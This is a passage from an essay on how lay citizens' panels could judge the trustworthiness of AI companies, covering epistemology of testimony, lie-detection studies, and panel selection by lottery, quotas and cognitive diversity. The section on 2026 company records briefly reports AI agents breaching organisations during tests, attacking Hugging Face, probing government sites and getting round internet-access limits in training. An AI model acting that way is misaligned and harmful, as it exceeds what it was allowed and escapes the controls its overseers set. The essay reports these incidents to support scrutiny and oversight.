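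Levy thinks track records are often no easier to use. A driver can tell that her new brake pads work, but not whether the old ones needed replacing. He concludes that people mostly use Goldman's criteria to extend the trust they already have to new sources, so the criteria won't help someone who starts out trusting the wrong people.

The brake pads are an uncomfortable comparison for AI safety. If a company delays a model and no disaster follows, the delay may have prevented one, or the model may have been harmless.

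Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, is more hopeful. She argues that anyone with a high-school education and web access can check whether scientists have relevant expertise, are honest, and answer their critics. In her example, someone claims that no fossils link one species to another. A palaeontologist lists a series of fossils linking four-legged land animals to whales, and the first speaker simply repeats the claim. A listener who knows nothing about fossils can still tell that the first speaker hasn't answered the palaeontologist.

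Anderson's approach works best where trustworthy experts agree, as they do on climate change. Where they don't yet agree, she advises lay people to suspend judgment. But Murphy and colleagues found that experts disagree widely about AI, so a panel that followed this advice would offer no judgment while companies went on releasing models. Anderson also gives most weight to the leaders of a field. In AI, many of them have a clear conflict of interest because they work for the companies whose claims are in question.

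I think Levy is right that these methods won't let lay people settle a dispute about how a model works. His objection is weaker when the question is how a company has behaved. Lay people can find out whether a company published a report on the day it promised without understanding machine learning. The company may dispute what the promise meant or offer an excuse, but juries routinely weigh arguments like these.

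### Five questions to ask about a company

Lay people could apply five heuristics, each of which can also mislead them:

1. **Who gains if people believe the claim?** A company that calls its model safe wants to sell it, so the claim needs more support than an admission that the model failed a test. But a claim that suits a company can still be true, and even a warning can be good advertising if it makes the product sound powerful.
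2. **Did the company keep its past promises?** This is the most direct evidence of integrity. It favours companies that promise little, though, because a company that never made a commitment can't break one.
3. **Does the company bear a cost?** Anyone can say that safety comes first. Cancelling a profitable product is harder to fake, provided that the company didn't have another reason to cancel it.
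4. **Can outsiders check?** A company that lets independent testers examine its models, and publish what they find, is asking people to take less on trust. Access on the company's own terms is worth less, since it can choose what the testers see.
5. **How fast does the company disclose failures?** A prompt report gives other people time to protect themselves. But a company that looks hard for failures will find more of them, and may seem worse than one that doesn't look.

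The fifth question is the easiest to get wrong. A panel that only counted the incidents each company reported would reward companies for hiding them. It should compare when staff discovered a failure with when they told the people affected, and ask who first reported the failure.

### Two companies' records in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both did things in 2026 that a panel could use as evidence, and neither company's record points in one direction.

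In February, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during wrongly configured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

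OpenAI notified Australia late about the portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that the company had also paused some training of its latest models for two weeks in the summer, after its AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A wider pause followed in September.

Later that month, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had dropped its plan for an October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

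| Event | In the company's favour | Against it | What a panel should ask |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic drops its pledge | It changed the policy openly, and one company's pause may achieve little if rivals carry on | A pledge to pause matters most when rivals are close, which is when this one no longer applies | Which other pledges could it withdraw in the same way? |
| Anthropic discloses breaches | It admitted something embarrassing | The tests went back about three months | When did staff first know? |
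| OpenAI notifies Australia late | It did give notice | A government can't respond to a problem it hasn't heard about | Who decided when to tell Australia, and why then? |
| OpenAI pauses training | Pauses slow down its own products | They followed failures instead of preventing them | What did the pauses cover, and what had changed when training resumed? |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | It gave up, or at least postponed, the income from a new model | Another public failure might have cost it more | Will it let outsiders see the test results? |

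I would give more weight to a sacrifice a company has already made than to a pledge. By that standard, OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence than an announcement that it takes safety seriously. But a panel can learn from that decision only how cautious the company was on one occasion, after several incidents had drawn attention to it, and not how it would act if nobody were watching.

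OpenAI's September pause in model training shows how a lay panel could do useful work without technical expertise. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) gives one trigger, an agent that got round limits on its internet access during training. The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* gives another, and dates those incidents to the summer. A panel that had read only these two reports could ask why the pause came only in late September if the summer incidents were the reason.

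### What a company's conduct can't show

A company can be honest and still be wrong. For example, checking whether the scientists in Cumbria had kept their promises, or who paid them, would not have revealed their mistake about the soil.

Several questions about the 2026 cases are technical in the same way. Anthropic attributed the breaches to how the tests were set up, and only someone who can examine the tests and the models' behaviour can judge whether that fully explains them. Lay people can establish that OpenAI paused training, but not whether the safeguards it added would stop an agent from escaping again. They also cannot tell whether GPT-6.1 Astra's failures were minor or dangerous.

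A panel of lay citizens can decide what evidence to demand. If a company says an outside laboratory has approved its model, the panel can ask who paid the laboratory, whether it could have published a bad result, and how long it had access to the model. Poor answers give the panel a reason to ignore the approval, but even if the answers are good, it needs a specialist to say whether the tests measured the right thing.

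This division of work also limits how much a company's good conduct should reassure anyone. A company that has kept every promise has shown integrity, but it may still be building something that nobody can control.

### Can people tell who is lying?

Panels usually hear from witnesses in person, but members probably can't tell whether an executive is being honest, even if they feel that they can. *Accuracy of deception judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges who tried to tell lies from truths without special aids or training. The judges were right 54% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. They recognised 47% of lies and 61% of truths.

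These figures imply that people judge 47% of lies and 39% of truths to be lies. If half of an executive's statements were lies, about 55% of the statements that a typical person judged to be lies would be lies. If only one statement in ten were a lie, that would fall to 12%. The second case may be more realistic, but studies of lying often use equal numbers of lies and truths. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) re-examines Bond and DePaulo's data with this in mind.

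People's idea of what a liar looks like doesn't help a panel much either. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) reports that people strongly associate lying with seeming incompetent (a correlation of .59). A nervous engineer who honestly describes a failed test could therefore make a worse impression than a polished spokesman who hides it.

Choosing the right people for the panel probably wouldn't solve this. Science News' *Lie defectives* describes a later analysis by Bond and DePaulo of how well individuals detect lies. Most people scored close to the average of 54%. The best score was about 75%, no higher than the top score expected if that many people had guessed. Experienced judges did no better than inexperienced ones. If individuals barely differ in this skill, demographic groups can't differ much in it, and mixing them won't produce a panel good at spotting liars.

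The evidence on judging organisations is less direct. In *Detecting Deceptive Discussions in Conference Calls*, Larcker and Zakolyukina (2012) trained computer models on what chief executives and finance chiefs told investors. They used later corrections to the accounts to identify calls that had probably been deceptive. The models did only 6 to 16% better than random guessing on new calls, so even a systematic analysis of executives' words reveals fairly little about whether they are being deceptive.

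Information from outsiders and employees seems more useful. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 cases of alleged fraud at large US companies. Employees revealed 17% of them, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the Securities and Exchange Commission, the main financial regulator. This supports asking whether outsiders can check a company, and suggests also asking whether its staff can speak to them without losing their jobs.

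Neither study tests whether lay people can pick out untrustworthy companies from their records. Researchers could test this by giving people the records of real firms up to, say, 2015, with the names removed, and asking them to predict which firms later broke the law or hid a failure. Comparing the predictions with what happened would show how reliable the five questions are and which of them help. The questions are a reasonable guide, but their error rate will be unknown until somebody does this for technology companies.

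### Why distrusting every company tells us little

Filling a panel with people who distrust every AI company would keep it from trusting a dishonest one, but its verdicts would not help identify which companies are trustworthy, because it would judge them all the same way.

Suppose that half of all AI companies are untrustworthy. A discerning judge flags 70% of the untrustworthy ones and 40% of the trustworthy ones. A cynical judge flags 95% and 90%. When one of them flags a company, the probability that it is untrustworthy becomes:

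*share of untrustworthy companies flagged ÷ (share of untrustworthy companies flagged + share of trustworthy companies flagged)*

This simple version of the formula works because we started from even odds.

| Judge | Flags untrustworthy companies | Flags trustworthy companies | Chance that a flagged company is untrustworthy | Chance that an unflagged company is untrustworthy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
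| Discerning | 70% | 40% | 64% | 33% |
| Cynical | 95% | 90% | 51% | 33% |

The discerning judge wrongly flags two out of every five trustworthy companies. Yet her warning raises the probability that a company is untrustworthy from 50% to 64%, while the cynic's raises it by about one percentage point. Even if twelve cynics judged independently and all flagged the same company, the probability would rise only to 66%, about the same as after one discerning judge's warning.

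The last column shows that when the cynic doesn't flag a company, that is as informative as when the discerning judge doesn't. But the cynic leaves only 7.5% of companies unflagged, compared with 45% for the discerning judge.

The useful measure of a panel member is how much more she trusts trustworthy companies than untrustworthy ones. Past mistreatment by a landlord or a benefits office might help her tell them apart by teaching her which excuses to doubt, or it might make her distrust every large organisation. Either effect would appear in a survey as lower trust.

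People also differ in their general readiness to trust, as Mayer and colleagues point out, and this makes the problem worse. Suppose half of the companies are untrustworthy, and two social groups are equally good at telling which ones, but one group is more suspicious. The more trusting group distrusts 70% of the untrustworthy companies and 40% of the trustworthy ones, while the more suspicious group distrusts about 85% and 60% respectively. In a survey, the first group would distrust 55% of companies overall and the second about 72%. This gap comes only from how readily each group distrusts a company, and neither group knows anything the other doesn't, but it could look like an important difference in judgment.

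Where a panel should set its threshold for distrusting a company is partly a question of values. Someone who thinks that trusting a bad company would be catastrophic should accept more false alarms than someone who mainly fears losing the benefits of AI. Including both kinds of people would make the panel's choice of threshold more representative, but it wouldn't make the panel better at telling trustworthy companies from untrustworthy ones.

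### Who distrusts AI companies?

Distrust of AI companies is common among both lay people and experts. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts in the second half of 2024. It found that 59% of the public and 55% of the experts had little or no confidence that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly.

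Distrust differed much more between experts with different types of employer than between the experts and the public. About 60% of experts at universities had little or no confidence in the companies, compared with 39% of experts at private companies. If we convert the percentages into standardised differences, as we did for the surveys of AI risk, the gap between the public and the experts is about 0.10, and the gap between the two groups of experts is about 0.53.

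*Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a University of Melbourne and KPMG survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, found more trust in AI among younger people and among those with a university education or a higher income. This finding is about trust in AI systems, though, and people can trust a chatbot's answers while distrusting the company that sells it.

Mixing demographic groups will change a panel's verdict on a company very little if the groups differ as little in trust as they do in most judgments of AI risk. Even large differences could reflect how suspicious each group is in general rather than how well it judges particular companies, and surveys that ask about "companies" as a whole can't separate the two. A better survey would describe what several unnamed companies had done and test whether one group was quicker to change its mind when the record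 was bad.

The gap between the two kinds of expert is more promising for a panel, though it doesn't show who is right. People who already trust AI companies may be more willing to work for them, and company staff may have seen careful work that outsiders haven't. But staff also depend on the company for their salaries and often own shares in it, which is the kind of interest Goldman tells novices to look for.

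Most people on a lay panel have no financial stake in AI companies, whatever their gender, ethnicity, age or class. That is a reason to include people from outside the industry. But a university researcher who takes no money from AI companies would also qualify, and could also interpret the test results.

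## How could a panel be chosen for the differences that matter?

Organisers can keep people with a financial stake in AI companies off a panel by asking candidates about their jobs and investments, but there is no equally simple question for finding people who think differently from one another. They can leave the mix to a lottery, set quotas for age or gender, give extra seats to certain groups, look for particular jobs, experiences or opinions, or try to measure how candidates reason.

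### Lotteries and refusals

In a pure lottery, everyone has the same chance of a seat and the organiser has no say in who gets one. This is valuable when a panel judges AI companies, because a government or company that chose the members could steer the verdict.

Chance can still produce a lopsided panel. In a lottery for 24 seats, one gender would take at least 17 about 6% of the time. More extreme imbalances are much less likely. *Boosting Sortition via Proportional Representation* (2024) warns that a lottery could fill a panel entirely with college graduates, but if half the population were graduates, the chance of this on a panel of 24 would be about 1 in 17 million.

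Refusals do more damage. In *The Limits of Representativeness in Citizens' Assemblies*, Spada and Peixoto (2025) report a median acceptance rate of 4% across the 343 cases with a usable figure in a panel database kept by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. They cite a study in which people's reasons for refusing included avoiding public meetings, feeling politically incapable and doubting that the panel would change anything.

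Suppose 30% of a population think institutions never listen, and 2% of them accept an invitation, compared with 5% of everyone else. These invented figures give an overall acceptance rate of about 4%. This group would then make up only about 15% of those who accept, and they may also be the people most inclined to question an AI company's promises.

Organisers usually try to correct for refusals with quotas. According to *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024), they invite a random sample of the population, then pick a panel from those who accept so that it matches the population on traits such as age and gender. But if people refuse because they think institutions never listen, an age quota will correct for their absence only if age predicts that belief. Spada and Peixoto point out that balancing a panel on observable traits doesn't correct for traits organisers can't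 observe.

Organisers also cannot set a quota for every combination of traits. Spada and Peixoto imagine dividing a population into five groups each by age, income, education and location, and into two by gender. That makes 1,250 combinations, but the median panel in the database has 40 members. Organisers therefore set most quotas for one trait at a time, so a panel can meet its targets for both age and ethnicity even if all its young members are White.

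### Landemore's case against oversampling

A lottery reproduces the population's mix of ways of thinking, including its lack of variety. Landemore considers whether an assembly would work better if it gave people with unusual perspectives more seats than their share of the population. She rejects the idea mainly because nobody can tell in advance which perspective the assembly will need.

Landemore has in mind a legislature whose members serve for years and may face a war, a financial crisis and a terrorist attack. Extra economists might help with the financial crisis, but if they all tended to be lenient towards banks, they could make other decisions worse. She thinks it is "silly at best" to predict whether an African American single mother or a white farmer will contribute more on topics that nobody has chosen yet.

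She also calls demographic quotas an "extremely clumsy and imperfect" way of adding cognitive diversity. But she concedes that rough quotas for gender or ethnicity might be better than nothing if people can decline to take part.

Much of this argument does not apply when a panel meets once to answer one known question. Landemore partly accepts this, saying that if we could guess an assembly's problems accurately enough, we should generally oversample deviant perspectives. She also mentions a 2001 Australian poll in which a sample of citizens discussed the situation of Aboriginal people. The organisers gave Aboriginal people, who were under 3% of the population, extra places so that they would form a critical mass.

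Landemore treats the Australian case as an exception, because a legislature doesn't know its topics in advance and can't usually identify a small, stable group with the relevant perspective. A panel on whether the government should let an AI system decide benefit claims is more like the Australian poll than a legislature, because its topic is known in advance and people who have claimed benefits are an obvious group to include.

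Her argument still has some force when the topic is broad. Benefit claimants would have no particular advantage if the same panel went on to discuss losing control of advanced AI. Even on a narrow question, the panel may lack a perspective that nobody thought to look for. How much this uncertainty matters depends on whether the panel is averaging estimates or searching for ideas.

### Balancing a panel to improve an average

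Suppose 24 people chosen by lottery each estimate how many safety incidents a company will report next year, and the organiser averages their answers. If the variance of individual estimates in the population is 1, the average has a sampling variance of 1/24, or about 0.0417, which measures how much it would change from one random panel to another.

Now suppose that a trait explains a share *r* of the variance in people's estimates. If each category of that trait gets exactly its share of seats, chance can no longer put too many people from one category on the panel. The sampling variance falls to (1 − *r*)/24:

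| Variance explained by the trait | Sampling variance of the average | Equivalent number of extra random members |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.0417 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.0413 | 0.2 |
| 6% | 0.0392 | 1.5 |

For two groups of equal size, these shares correspond to differences of about 0.2 and 0.5 standard deviations. In the first case, an organiser with a panel of 24 would gain less from balancing it than from inviting one more person at random.

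Demographic quotas seem to do just as little to balance a panel's opinions. Kalayci, Varsamis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies*, surveyed 1,151 people in the UK and simulated panels drawn from them. Panels chosen with quotas for traits such as gender, age, ethnicity and education matched the group's spread of concern about climate change no better than panels chosen purely by lottery. Adding a quota for political party hardly helped, and only a quota for climate concern itself made a substantial difference.

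The respondents also chose which of two imaginary candidates would better represent them. A shared party mattered more to them than any demographic trait. When the panel's topic was the climate, so did a shared level of concern about climate change. These choices are evidence about which panels people would accept as fair, but not about which would judge well. They suggest that organisers who use only demographic quotas leave out what people care about most in a representative.

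### Looking for a rare idea

Demographic selection can matter much more when a panel needs just one person to think of something. Suppose, again as an illustration, that one group makes up a tenth of the population. Of its members, 10% know about a particular danger, compared with 1% of everyone else. The chance that at least one member of a 24-person panel knows about it is:

*1 − (0.9 to the power of the group's seats × 0.99 to the power of the other seats)*

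For a lottery, we use the population's overall rate of 1.9% for every seat. The table adds two other cases. In one, the organiser gives eight seats to one group, but the knowledge is concentrated in a different group of the same size. In the other, the organiser finds a job in which half the workers know about the danger.

| How the organiser fills the 24 seats | Chance that someone knows |
| --- | --- |
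| Excludes the group | 21% |
| Pure lottery | 37% |
| Proportional quota (two or three seats for the group) | 35% or 41% |
| Eight seats for the group | 63% |
| Eight seats for the wrong group | 33% |
| Two seats for people in the relevant job | 80% |

Excluding the group does a lot of harm, but a quota that matches its share of the population is hardly better than a lottery. Giving the group several times that share of the seats brings a much larger gain.

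The table also shows how far Landemore's objection holds. If there were ten groups of equal size and the organiser picked one at random for the extra seats, the chance of finding the idea would be about 36%, slightly lower than with a lottery. So an organiser who has no idea which group has the knowledge should use a lottery. But picking the right group raises the chance by 26 percentage points, while picking the wrong one lowers it by only about 4, so oversampling is worthwhile if the organiser has at least a one in eight chance of picking the right group.

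The calculation assumes that someone who knows about the danger will mention it and that the others will listen. It also depends on people in the group being ten times as likely as everyone else to know about it. If 2% of the group and 1% of everyone else knew, giving the group eight seats would raise the chance that someone on the panel knew only from 23% to 28%.

Oversampling is a problem when the panel votes, because if a tenth of the population has a third of the seats, the result no longer shows what risk the public would accept. An organiser could give the group's votes less weight, but Spada and Peixoto note that this conflicts with the principle that every participant's vote counts equally. It would be simpler to have an oversampled panel list the dangers and a separate, proportional panel decide which are acceptable.

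### Choosing by job, experience or opinion

In the last row of the table, two people who do the relevant work improve the search more than eight people from a group in which only a tenth have that knowledge. De Oliveira and Nisbett likewise advise looking for traits that correlate with judgments more strongly than demographic categories do. For a panel on AI in benefit offices, useful traits might be past experience of having a claim refused or of working as a claims officer.

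Spada and Peixoto reach a compatible conclusion for a different reason. Since small panels can't represent a whole population, they suggest using such panels to correct specific failures of inclusion. For example, if a government has consulted AI companies and university researchers about a system that will decide people's claims, but has not consulted any claimants, the organiser could invite claimants to the panel.

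Somebody has to decide which experience is relevant, and a company that funded a panel could call for "experience of using AI" and fill the seats with satisfied customers. To prevent this, an independent body could publish the categories before recruitment starts, with members drawn by lottery from each one. The organiser could also keep most seats for the general public, in case the useful perspective is one nobody foresaw.

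Selecting people by opinion is the surest way to avoid a panel made up almost entirely of AI enthusiasts or of their opponents. The results of Kalayci and colleagues suggest that demographic quotas don't reliably prevent this. But people's opinions may differ only because their values do, so a balance of opinions doesn't guarantee cognitive diversity.

People can also lie more easily about their opinions than about their age or previous jobs, which are easier to check. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* examines how much someone can improve their chance of selection by giving false answers. If few volunteers say they trust AI companies, anyone who says they do will have an unusually good chance of a seat, which a campaigner could exploit.

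### Measuring how people differ

An organiser could build a detailed profile of each candidate and choose people whose profiles differ, rather than relying on one proxy. Pescetelli, Rutherford and Rahwan tried something close to this in *Multi-trait diversity of online groups improves geo-political forecasting accuracy*. They profiled volunteers on 29 traits, some of them demographic, and grouped them with people who were either very similar to them or very different. The groups forecast eight political events, such as whether Hungary's governing parties would win at least 133 seats. Participants first forecast alone, then searched online, then discussed the questions with their group.

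The table shows the estimated error of the groups' forecasts, on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 2. For the small groups, the researchers combined the forecasts of several groups.

| Group size | Similar members | Different members |
| --- | --- | --- |
| About 25 | 0.171 | 0.091 |
| About 5 | 0.070 | 0.101 |

Diversity seemed to help the large groups and, if anything, to hurt the small ones. This evidence is weak because there was only one large group of each kind, and the effects of diversity were no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. The profiles also mixed many kinds of trait, and participants differed mainly in ways related to ethnicity, culture and politics, so the experiment doesn't isolate differences in reasoning.

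After participants searched online, those with more different profiles made less correlated forecasts (*r* = −0.39). Before the search, the similarity of two people's profiles had no clear connection with how similar their forecasts were. Perhaps different people look for different things. If so, a panel whose members all read the same briefing pack would lose some of the variety its organiser had recruited, and giving members time to find evidence for themselves would help.

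Spada and Peixoto ask whether organisers should include decision-making styles among their quotas. A questionnaire about style could detect only the differences its writer had thought of, which is the weakness FJehn pointed out. It might be better to have volunteers try a sample of the panel's work. They could read a one-page account of a company that missed a safety deadline and write down what they would want to know next. Organisers could then choose people who asked different questions.

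This would come much closer to measuring Page's perspectives and heuristics than age or ethnicity does. But it would favour people who write easily, and an extra task might put off more of the people who already tend to refuse. Organisers could reduce both problems by paying volunteers and letting them answer aloud.

### Giving members different methods

Creating cognitive diversity may be easier than recruiting for it. Steffen Keck and Wenjie Tang created it in *Enhancing the Wisdom of the Crowd With Cognitive-Process Diversity* by mixing intuitive and analytical judges. In the first experiment, the intuitive judges had seven seconds per question, while the analytical judges had unlimited time and were told to ignore first impressions. A third group had unlimited time and no particular instructions.

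The three experiments had 152, 98 and 3,695 participants. The first asked for the dates of historical events, the second for the probabilities of football results, and the third for people's weight, judged from a photograph. These are the average errors of crowds of 20, which is close to the size of a small panel:

| Task | Analytical | Intuitive | No instructions | Half analytical, half intuitive |
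| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dates (years) | 92.1 | 88.3 | 84.7 | 63.0 |
| Football (percentage points from betting odds) | 16.0 | 14.4 | 15.8 | 10.7 |
| Weight (pounds) | 27.3 | 33.6 | 29.0 | 20.0 |

The mixed crowds' errors were between a quarter and a third smaller than those of crowds given no instructions, and their members' mistakes were less alike. In the football experiment, the average correlation between two judges' errors was .79 when both were analytical, .83 when both were intuitive, and only .41 when there was one of each.

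A panel could easily copy this when it has to estimate a number. Half the members would write a quick first estimate, the other half would work through the evidence, and the organiser would average the results before any discussion. Keck and Tang caution that intuition may be much less accurate on some tasks, such as those requiring formal logic, and adding very poor estimates probably wouldn't help. Making a forecast that depends on a long chain of technical steps may be one of those tasks.

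People are poor at detecting lies, so first impressions would be a bad way to judge whether a company's witnesses are honest. Panel members could instead split the work between tables. One table could compare the company's promises with its actions, another could trace who paid for its safety tests, and a third could look for people who had complained. Each table would reach a provisional verdict before hearing from the others. Keck and Tang didn't test this, but it applies the same principle of making people's mistakes less alike.

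### A test that organisers could run

Any panel could help show which differences matter. Before the discussion, each member would write down a judgment and the reasons for it. Two people who don't know who wrote what would then merge the reasons that mean the same thing. The organiser would count how many of the resulting reasons came from only one gender, age group, ethnic group or class.

The raw count would be misleading, because a reason that only one person gives is always unique to that person's group. Even shared reasons can be unique to a group by chance. On a panel of twelve women and twelve men, two people who give the same reason will be of the same gender 48% of the time by chance alone. The figure is 22% for three people and 9% for four.

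Suppose the members give 20 reasons, of which ten come from two members each, six from three members each, and four from four members each. If gender made no difference, we would expect six or seven of the 20 to come only from women or only from men. Finding 13 would therefore be a sign that women and men notice different things, but finding seven would not. When groups differ in size, the organiser can estimate the expected number by using a computer to shuffle the group labels among the members a few thousand times, counting the reasons that come from one group only after each shuffle, and averaging the counts.

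Organisers could use the same records to compare demographic categories with other traits. If claims officers and benefit claimants gave more unique reasons than chance would predict, but women and men didn't, the next organiser would know to reserve seats by experience. One panel is too small to settle this, so organisers would need to put the same question to several panels and pool the results. Pooling would also help with reasons that only one person on a panel gives, since someone on another panel may give them too.

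A unique reason may also be wrong or irrelevant. Specialists who don't know who wrote the reasons could mark which are true and relevant, and the organisers could check which of those appear in the panel's final report. If women and men on several panels gave different good reasons but the reports left most of them out, the organisers would need to change how the panels discuss the question rather than whom they invite.
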